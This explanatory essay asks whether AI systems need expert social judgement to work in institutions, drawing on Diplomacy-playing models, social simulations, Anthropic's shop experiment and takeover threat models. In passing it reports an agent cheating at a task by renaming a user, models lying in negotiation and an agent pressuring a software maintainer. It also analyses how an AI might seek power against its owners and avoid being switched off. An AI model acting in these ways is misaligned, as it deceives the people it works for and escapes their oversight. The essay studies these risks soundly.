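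Much of what Cicero does is deliberation in an unusually pure form, because it makes a plan before it writes a message and anyone can read that plan. But it also had to learn human customs of play. Programs that learn only by playing against copies of themselves become unbeatable at two-player games such as chess, yet one such program did badly at Diplomacy with people, even in a version without talk, because its play did not fit what human allies expected. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore penalised Cicero during training for straying too far from how people play. Cicero absorbed these customs from records of games, without anyone writing them down for it, much as Collins thinks a member of a society absorbs its rules, although Cicero had never belonged to a society.

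Cicero's wins at Diplomacy do not prove that it was good with people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues had it play about two dozen more games against people, including top players, for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They asked everyone to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and counted it as persuasion when a player switched to a move that someone else had suggested. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players. They could also reliably tell which player was Cicero.

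Cicero's honesty was partly built in, because its messages were normally based on the move it really intended to make. Its victories seem to have come from strategy. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three of the seven copies exchange either ordinary messages, messages confined to moves, or random messages from old games. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centres, which could be chance, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages may have made little difference in those games because copies of one program already play as the others expect. Still, the result is a reason not to infer social skill from success, since a person who moved the pieces as well as Cicero did could have won without much of it.

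Such systems can also find strong play that people overlook. In the version of Diplomacy where players can't talk, a related program called Diplodocus tended to play Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval one. The expert player Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that his own games came to include ideas from Diplodocus.

### General models as allies and enemies

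Cicero could only play Diplomacy. By 2025, ordinary language models could play the full game without special training if given a description of the board in words and a list of legal moves. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better. Between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders were invalid, a type of mistake unrelated to understanding people.

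OpenAI's o3 was one of the two strongest players. Other players usually turn against whoever is growing fastest, but they stayed friendly towards o3 even as its army grew. These friendships may also have held o3 back. It was clearly ahead of its closest rival, Kimi-K2, in games without negotiation, but scored about the same in games with it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. With only 20 games in each condition, though, part of the change could be luck.

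They also staged a crisis in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of messages to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. But the other countries were all played by copies of one small model, which also tended to obey a fake official command. The result may reflect that model's gullibility more than what would work on a suspicious person.

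*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) argues that research on language models in Diplomacy has focused on who wins and neglected the negotiation. Talk is easier to study in games about hidden loyalties, such as Among Us, the subject of *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In Among Us, secret impostors hunt down a crew, and the players hold meetings and vote on whom to throw out. Researchers can compare what each agent said with its real role and with how the others voted. The manager on Monday also had to work out which friendly person was on the other side, but she had known him for years and could not throw him out even if she identified him correctly.

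### Simulated colleagues

SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, simulates more ordinary dealings. Two characters, such as a buyer and a seller or two friends who want the same thing, meet with private goals that partly conflict. A judge, usually a language model, scores each character on whether it reached its goal, kept its secrets and broke any social rules, and on how the relationship fared. In the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 reached its goals less often than people did.

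Scoring the relationship separately improves on most games, where a player can win while angering everyone else. The judge is the weak point. When a later project trained a small model on these scenarios, the language model that scored it rated its progress more highly than people did. A system trained on an automatic judge's scores may learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly, even if people would not.

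TheAgentCompany, which Frank Xu and colleagues built in 2024, simulates a small software firm. An agent has to finish office tasks using the firm's websites and chat system, where language models play the colleagues. Agents at the time completed only a minority of the tasks, and many of their failures were not social, as when some could not get past a pop-up window.

Two of the reported failures involved colleagues. One agent asked whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting the person. The other could not find the colleague it needed, so it gave a different user that colleague's name. Only the first failure comes close to a social blunder, because a considerate newcomer would have understood that they were meant to say hello to the person named. The second agent was cheating at its task. Both failures come from models that developers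 have long since replaced, and the simulated colleagues had no grudges, budgets or careers to protect.

### A shopkeeper that could not say no

Real customers proved harder to deal with. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. It looked for products, wrote to what it believed were wholesalers, and handled requests from employees who wanted to buy something. The shop lost money. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* quotes the company as concluding that "we would not hire Claudius".

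Only some of Claudius's failures were social. Employees talked it into discounts and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Those were social failures because a shopkeeper has to notice when customers are trying to take advantage, and sometimes has to disappoint them. Its other mistakes had little to do with understanding people. It sold high-margin goods at a loss, through poor arithmetic or poor attention, and, most strangely, forgot that it had no body.

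In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and software to track customers, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that money-losing weeks largely disappeared. The Decoder attributes this to better software and "more bureaucracy", but adds that people could still manipulate the agents, which tended to be too friendly unless they had strict guidelines.

Anthropic changed several things at once, so the profits don't show that Claudius became a better judge of customers. Strict procedures can make such judgement less necessary. For example, a rule against selling below cost protects a shopkeeper who can't tell whether a customer is sincere. The customers were also unusual, because they worked for an AI company and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with. Staff at an ordinary office might have taken less advantage of Claudius, though a fraudster would have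 taken more.

The friendliness that cost Claudius money resembles the warmth that helped agents in the negotiation competition. Those agents knew from the start that they were bargaining. Customers who chat, joke and then ask for a favour don't announce that they are bargaining, so part of the skill is recognising when a conversation has become a negotiation.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured the maintainer of an open-source software project, who refused to give in.

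### Fourteen minutes and six months

AI systems have matched experienced professionals at one of these tasks, changing a stranger's mind in a short written conversation. They had not done so at two others, forming alliances through talk and resisting customers who wanted something for nothing. The evidence on those two tasks comes mostly from systems that developers have since replaced, and current models may have overcome some of the difficulties. The experiments described here don't show whether AI systems can match experts when bargaining against them.

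Nobody has properly tested face-to-face persuasion by a machine, or how well an agent handles a meeting in which several people want different things. The most important gap is that none of these experiments followed the same agent and the same people through several months of working together, and a relationship can go wrong in ways that would not show up in a single conversation. Suppose an agent says something seriously offensive in 1 per cent of its conversations. In a study with one conversation per person, 99 participants in 100 would notice nothing wrong. A colleague who talked to it twice a week for six months would have 52 conversations, and the chance that none of them included such a remark would be 0.99⁵², or about 59 per cent.

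Over months, people can also check what they have been told. In the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, but participants did not come back later to challenge them. A colleague who voted to close a warehouse because of 37 claims, several of them false, would discover the errors as deliveries came in and might not listen next time. A tactic that persuaded people in a short experiment could therefore fail over months. Alternatively, people might forgive an assistant that is usually helpful, as they forgive colleagues who exaggerate.

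A direct test would assign some teams an AI agent and others a capable new employee, each with the job of getting agreement on shared decisions. After six months, researchers could count how often colleagues still brought problems to the newcomer when they were free to go to someone else. They could also ask the newcomer before each vote to predict who would vote no.

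## Whether an AI needs expert social judgement to act in institutions

An agent might do badly in such a test, never guess who would vote no, and still close the warehouse because the directors had told it to decide. People who think that an AI needs expert social judgement have to explain why such cases would be rare. Their argument runs:

1. Institutions act through people.
2. People cooperate with those they trust.
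3. Winning trust takes expert social judgement.
4. So an AI without expert social judgement will be ineffective in institutions.

Institutions act mostly through people, although software already does part of the work. A bank's computer can reject a loan application without anyone looking at it, in which case an agent applying for the loan has no one to persuade.

The claim about trust leaves out other reasons for cooperating. People also help because somebody pays them, because a superior told them to, or because the request is too small to argue about. Much of the trust in institutions is also impersonal. A customer hands her savings to a clerk she has never met because she trusts the bank, and would do so even if the clerk were rude.

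Winning trust doesn't always take expert social judgement, since people also trust whatever has worked before. An agent that has supplied correct figures for two years will have earned some trust without judging anyone's mood. But this trust is narrow, and a colleague who believes the agent's figures may still not tell it that he is about to resign.

The hardest part of the claim to defend is that an AI's social judgement must be expert. Most people who work in firms and ministries judge others less well than an experienced negotiator does, and they still get things done. How much of the claim holds depends on whether the AI is doing delegated work, running an organisation, or trying to gain power that nobody granted it.

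### Delegated work

When a manager sends an agent to collect delivery figures from four departments, the department heads answer because of her position, so the agent needs little social skill of its own.

An AI with authority in an institution can get people to answer its questions more reliably than it can get them to answer candidly. A department head who resents a request can send the figures late, in an awkward format, and with the embarrassing months missing. An AI with some social judgement might suspect this from his tone, but one without it could ask for the original delivery records, which would often work just as well.

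Technical usefulness can also substitute for social judgement. Offices put up with a tactless engineer if she is the only one who can fix the payment system, and they might put up with a tactless agent for the same reason. But this depends on the agent being hard to replace. If three companies sell equally good agents, the firm can choose the one that annoys people least.

The manager and the agent can also divide the work. The agent estimates the cost of the closure and lists what each committee member stands to lose. The manager does the talking over coffee, so only she needs to be good with people. The agent then relies on her to succeed, as most junior staff rely on their managers.

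Some work delegated to an agent consists of dealing with people, such as handling complaints or telling staff about redundancies. These tasks require social judgement, but usually only at the level of a competent employee.

### Trying again

An AI can also make up for poor judgement with persistence, because it can approach many people with little effort. Suppose an expert wins approval for a proposal 60 per cent of the time in one try, and a novice only 10 per cent. If the novice's tries are independent, the chance that all nine of nine tries fail is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. The novice therefore has a 61 per cent chance of winning approval at least once in nine tries, about the same as the expert's chance in one.

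The result changes if each failure carries a 20 per cent risk that people will exclude the novice and hear no more proposals. To reach another try, the novice must fail (0.9) and escape exclusion (0.8), which has a probability of 0.72. The chance of success within nine tries is then

0.1 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … + 0.72⁸) = 0.34

and even with unlimited tries it comes to only 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.36. The novice can eventually match the expert's single try only if the risk of exclusion is below about 7 per cent. The expert can try again too, and with the 20 per cent risk would eventually succeed 88 per cent of the time.

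Repeated attempts can replace social judgement only where each failure does little harm. An agent that sells printer paper by email can hear nothing from 990 of a thousand firms and still have ten orders. A manager who needs to win a vote among four colleagues on Thursday has too few people and too little time to rely on repetition.

The calculation also assumes that one refusal doesn't make the next more likely. If the novice's 10 per cent means that one person in ten likes its manner and the other nine never will, asking the same person nine times leaves the chance at 10 per cent. The novice has to find new people or learn something from each refusal. Copies of an AI also share a reputation, so a firm that bans one copy for an offensive remark will probably ban them all, whereas one human salesperson's remark needn't count against the others.

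### Running an organisation

The head of an organisation has authority that comes with the post, and American company law may not require a person to hold it. Fortune (2023) quotes Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, as saying that incorporation laws put a company's affairs under the direction of its board and don't require a chief executive. On that reading, a board could leave the post empty and have an AI do the work. As Fortune points out, the AI would have to do the whole job, which includes settling quarrels between deputies and reassuring nervous lenders.

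An AI with a budget could hire people for the work that needs expert social judgement. It might choose them almost as well without such judgement, by ignoring charm and relying on work records and trial periods, because Shanteau's review found that professional personnel selectors perform poorly. Supervising the people it hired would be harder. A negotiator can report that a deal was impossible when he hardly tried, and an agent that can't tell may have to pay a second negotiator to check. Money also can't always replace social skill, because paying a committee member for his vote is bribery.

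If other AI systems did most of the firm's work, there would be fewer people to manage. A reader commenting on Patel's essay argues that AI systems face far fewer barriers to communicating with each other than with people, and that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and share memories. In a firm run by copies, they would not need informal conversations to find out what another department thinks.

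Copies of an AI would also share its blind spots. If one fails to notice that a client has taken offence, the others probably will too, so their agreement adds little evidence. Automating most of a process also doesn't remove the need to deal with people. If a plan needs ten approvals and software gives nine of them, the person who gives the tenth can still stop it.

### Patel's automated firms

Patel expects automated firms to "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone. In his view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate gives him authority. Patel thinks we have got the wrong idea of where power comes from by looking at games such as Diplomacy, which isolate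 and reward strategic reasoning.

Patel models the automated firm on a whole society. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with a nation's success. The evidence for the national correlation is weaker, because IQ data for many countries are poor.

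Patel's view supports part of the necessity argument, because if power depends on trust, an AI that nobody trusts won't have much power. But it weakens the claim that earning trust takes expert social judgement, since a firm can earn trust by delivering good products on time. Someone who buys steel bolts cares about the price and the delivery date, and may never speak to the seller.

Patel's critics think he understates the danger. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay argues that people must combine many different abilities to pursue a large goal, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. But thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI could pursue a shared goal without such a leader, and people might struggle to notice or stop them. One could also argue that outcompeting is similar to outthinking, since a retailer beats its rivals partly by thinking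 harder about what to stock.

These replies make social skill look less necessary, but they leave out what happens when a firm becomes very large. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader worries about a trading program that acquires a significant share of the world's wealth. Another answers that the world would close the stock markets rather than allow this. That may be too confident, but a firm that had automated half an industry would attract attention from ministers, unions and courts, and low prices would not settle all their objections. An AI could therefore compete for years without expert social judgement, but need it once its success began to frighten people.

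### Power that nobody granted

Social judgement looks most necessary for an AI that seeks power against its owners' wishes, because it cannot act on anyone else's authority and its failures have serious consequences. If it needs twenty accomplices and each person it approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. If it chose people well enough to cut the risk to 1 per cent each, that chance would rise to 82 per cent.

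An AI might instead look for a method that involves fewer people. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's list of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which would help it win support and escape human control. The others are strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI might use one to get another, for example by using skill at AI research to build the social skill it lacks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* adds that an AI could get human researchers to help it by manipulating them or by having plenty of money.

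On this account, social skill is one route among several. Bostrom counts any ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, which is far beyond expert level. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that large gains in intelligence always bring large gains in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal during evolution before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

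In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. An AI that grows rich or invents a useful machine gains power to do things, but people don't necessarily lose any power. Bales argues that an AI might also want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering, for example by switching it off.

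Both reasons apply only within a range of ability that Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak AI can't get power over people, and a very strong one may neither need their labour nor be threatened by them. He leaves open whether the zone exists, since any AI that could control people might already be able to do without them.

Even within the zone, trade may work better than force. People would fight back against force, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, whereas trade gets the work done and gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. If Bales is right, an AI would need to deal with people for only part of its development, and perhaps mostly as an employer or a trading partner, roles that people of ordinary tact fill every day. Among the claims that bear on whether AI could gain great power, he also lists the claim that people will voluntarily hand it over. If they do, the AI would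 not need to be especially persuasive.

*The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) gives a reason to expect the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be weak at this kind of judgement. Developers can train a system well only when they can evaluate its results. They can check an engineering design fairly quickly, but it takes years to find out whether a long-term strategy was wise. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human wisdom, but there was much less selection pressure on engineering ability, because once one person invented the spear, everyone else could copy it.

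The argument applies better to social skills whose results can be seen quickly. A developer can learn within minutes whether a message changed somebody's mind. If an alliance takes six months to succeed or fail, a developer that followed ten thousand alliances at once would still get only twenty rounds of results in ten years.

Seth Herd replied to Lee that people learn wisdom mainly from stories of other people's successes and failures, which an AI can also read. Lee answered that these stories are a biased sample, because people repeat the ones that surprise them or confirm what they already believe. Lee guessed that an unwise person who studied such stories for decades might end up only one standard deviation wiser.

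Lee still worries about an AI that is poor at strategy. If it could build self-replicating machines, it might need no better grasp of strategy than a chatbot has, or it could design a successor with better judgement. But nobody has achieved the engineering needed for the self-replicating machines, and an AI would need a laboratory and materials to try, which it would probably have to get from people. Lee does think methods for controlling an AI would be more likely to work if it were poor at strategy.

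Another argument is that an AI slightly more persuasive than any human could gain power through people, though it would probably find a quicker way. Some politicians became dictators with only human abilities, so an AI could find a suitable person and help him. If each candidate had a 1 per cent chance of success, backing a hundred would give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. If each candidate also had a 2 per cent chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that none of the hundred did would be only 13 per cent. Sceptics add that people push back against anyone visibly gaining power, and that the famous dictators benefited from wars and crises they hadn't planned. An AI could wait for a crisis, but it would then have to keep the loyalty of a dictator who controlled the police and might no longer want its advice.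 Even if slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough, an AI might succeed with less.

### How far anyone can predict people

There may also be a limit on how well any mind could manage people. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, argues for such a limit on the basis of chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny uncertainties until prediction fails. *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, also by AI Impacts, gives an example in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disc. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

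AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence that neurons can behave chaotically, which makes some details of a brain's behaviour unpredictable in less than a second. If so, an AI could not copy somebody's brain in software, try out a thousand remarks on the copy and pick the one that works. It would have to use rules of thumb about people, as a manager does. AI Impacts therefore thinks it plausible that there is a fairly low limit on how well an AI could manipulate people. Some behaviour is still easy to predict, such as most staff coming to work on Monday, and AI Impacts does not claim otherwise.

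Critics reply that success rarely depends on such predictions. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that skilled players score highly anyway by keeping the ball on paths where they can still control it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would apply to humans, who do make plans. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, which introduced the AI Impacts work, notes that people are already easy to manipulate and that many humans do it well.

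The critics are right about the sort of judgement the manager uses. She needs to know how a colleague will vote, and the exact firing of his neurons makes no difference unless he is wavering. Limits on prediction matter more for elaborate schemes. If a scheme needs ten people to react as planned, and each does so 90 per cent of the time, it works 35 per cent of the time. If the agent can check after each step and retry once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole scheme works 90 per cent of the time. AI Impacts makes a related point, that controlling a chaotic system requires correcting errors faster than they grow. An agent in daily contact with people can keep making corrections as long as they keep talking to it.

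According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that because prediction has limits, intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. A chief executive with AI advisers might therefore do as well as an AI in charge. They cite evidence that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

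AI Impacts finds this unconvincing. Chief executives may need charm as well as intelligence, which would produce the same pattern if the two trade off against each other. The AI would also still have an advantage, even if a smaller one. And the gap can be tiny, since the heads of large Swedish companies scored almost as high as lawyers and judges.

### Who answers for the decision

Even an AI with perfect judgement of people generally can't, at present, own a company or sign a contract in its own name. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be a human being. So even if a board can do without a chief executive, its own members can't be AIs. Legislatures could change such rules, but until they do, a person or a company has to hold the AI's money and sign contracts on its behalf.

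An AI's lack of accountability is a separate limit on its role in institutions. People often rely on an official partly because they know she will suffer if she is careless or dishonest. A surgeon can lose her licence, and a director can be taken to court. An AI has no licence, savings or liberty to lose. A bank considering a loan to an automated firm will want to know who must repay it if the forecasts are wrong, even if the AI has skilfully put the bank's negotiator at ease.

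The usual answer is to have a person approve what the AI decides. If she studies each decision, the AI can do only what it can justify to her. But if it sends her 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She will probably approve nearly all of them, and if one goes badly wrong, a court may hold her responsible for a decision she barely had time to read.
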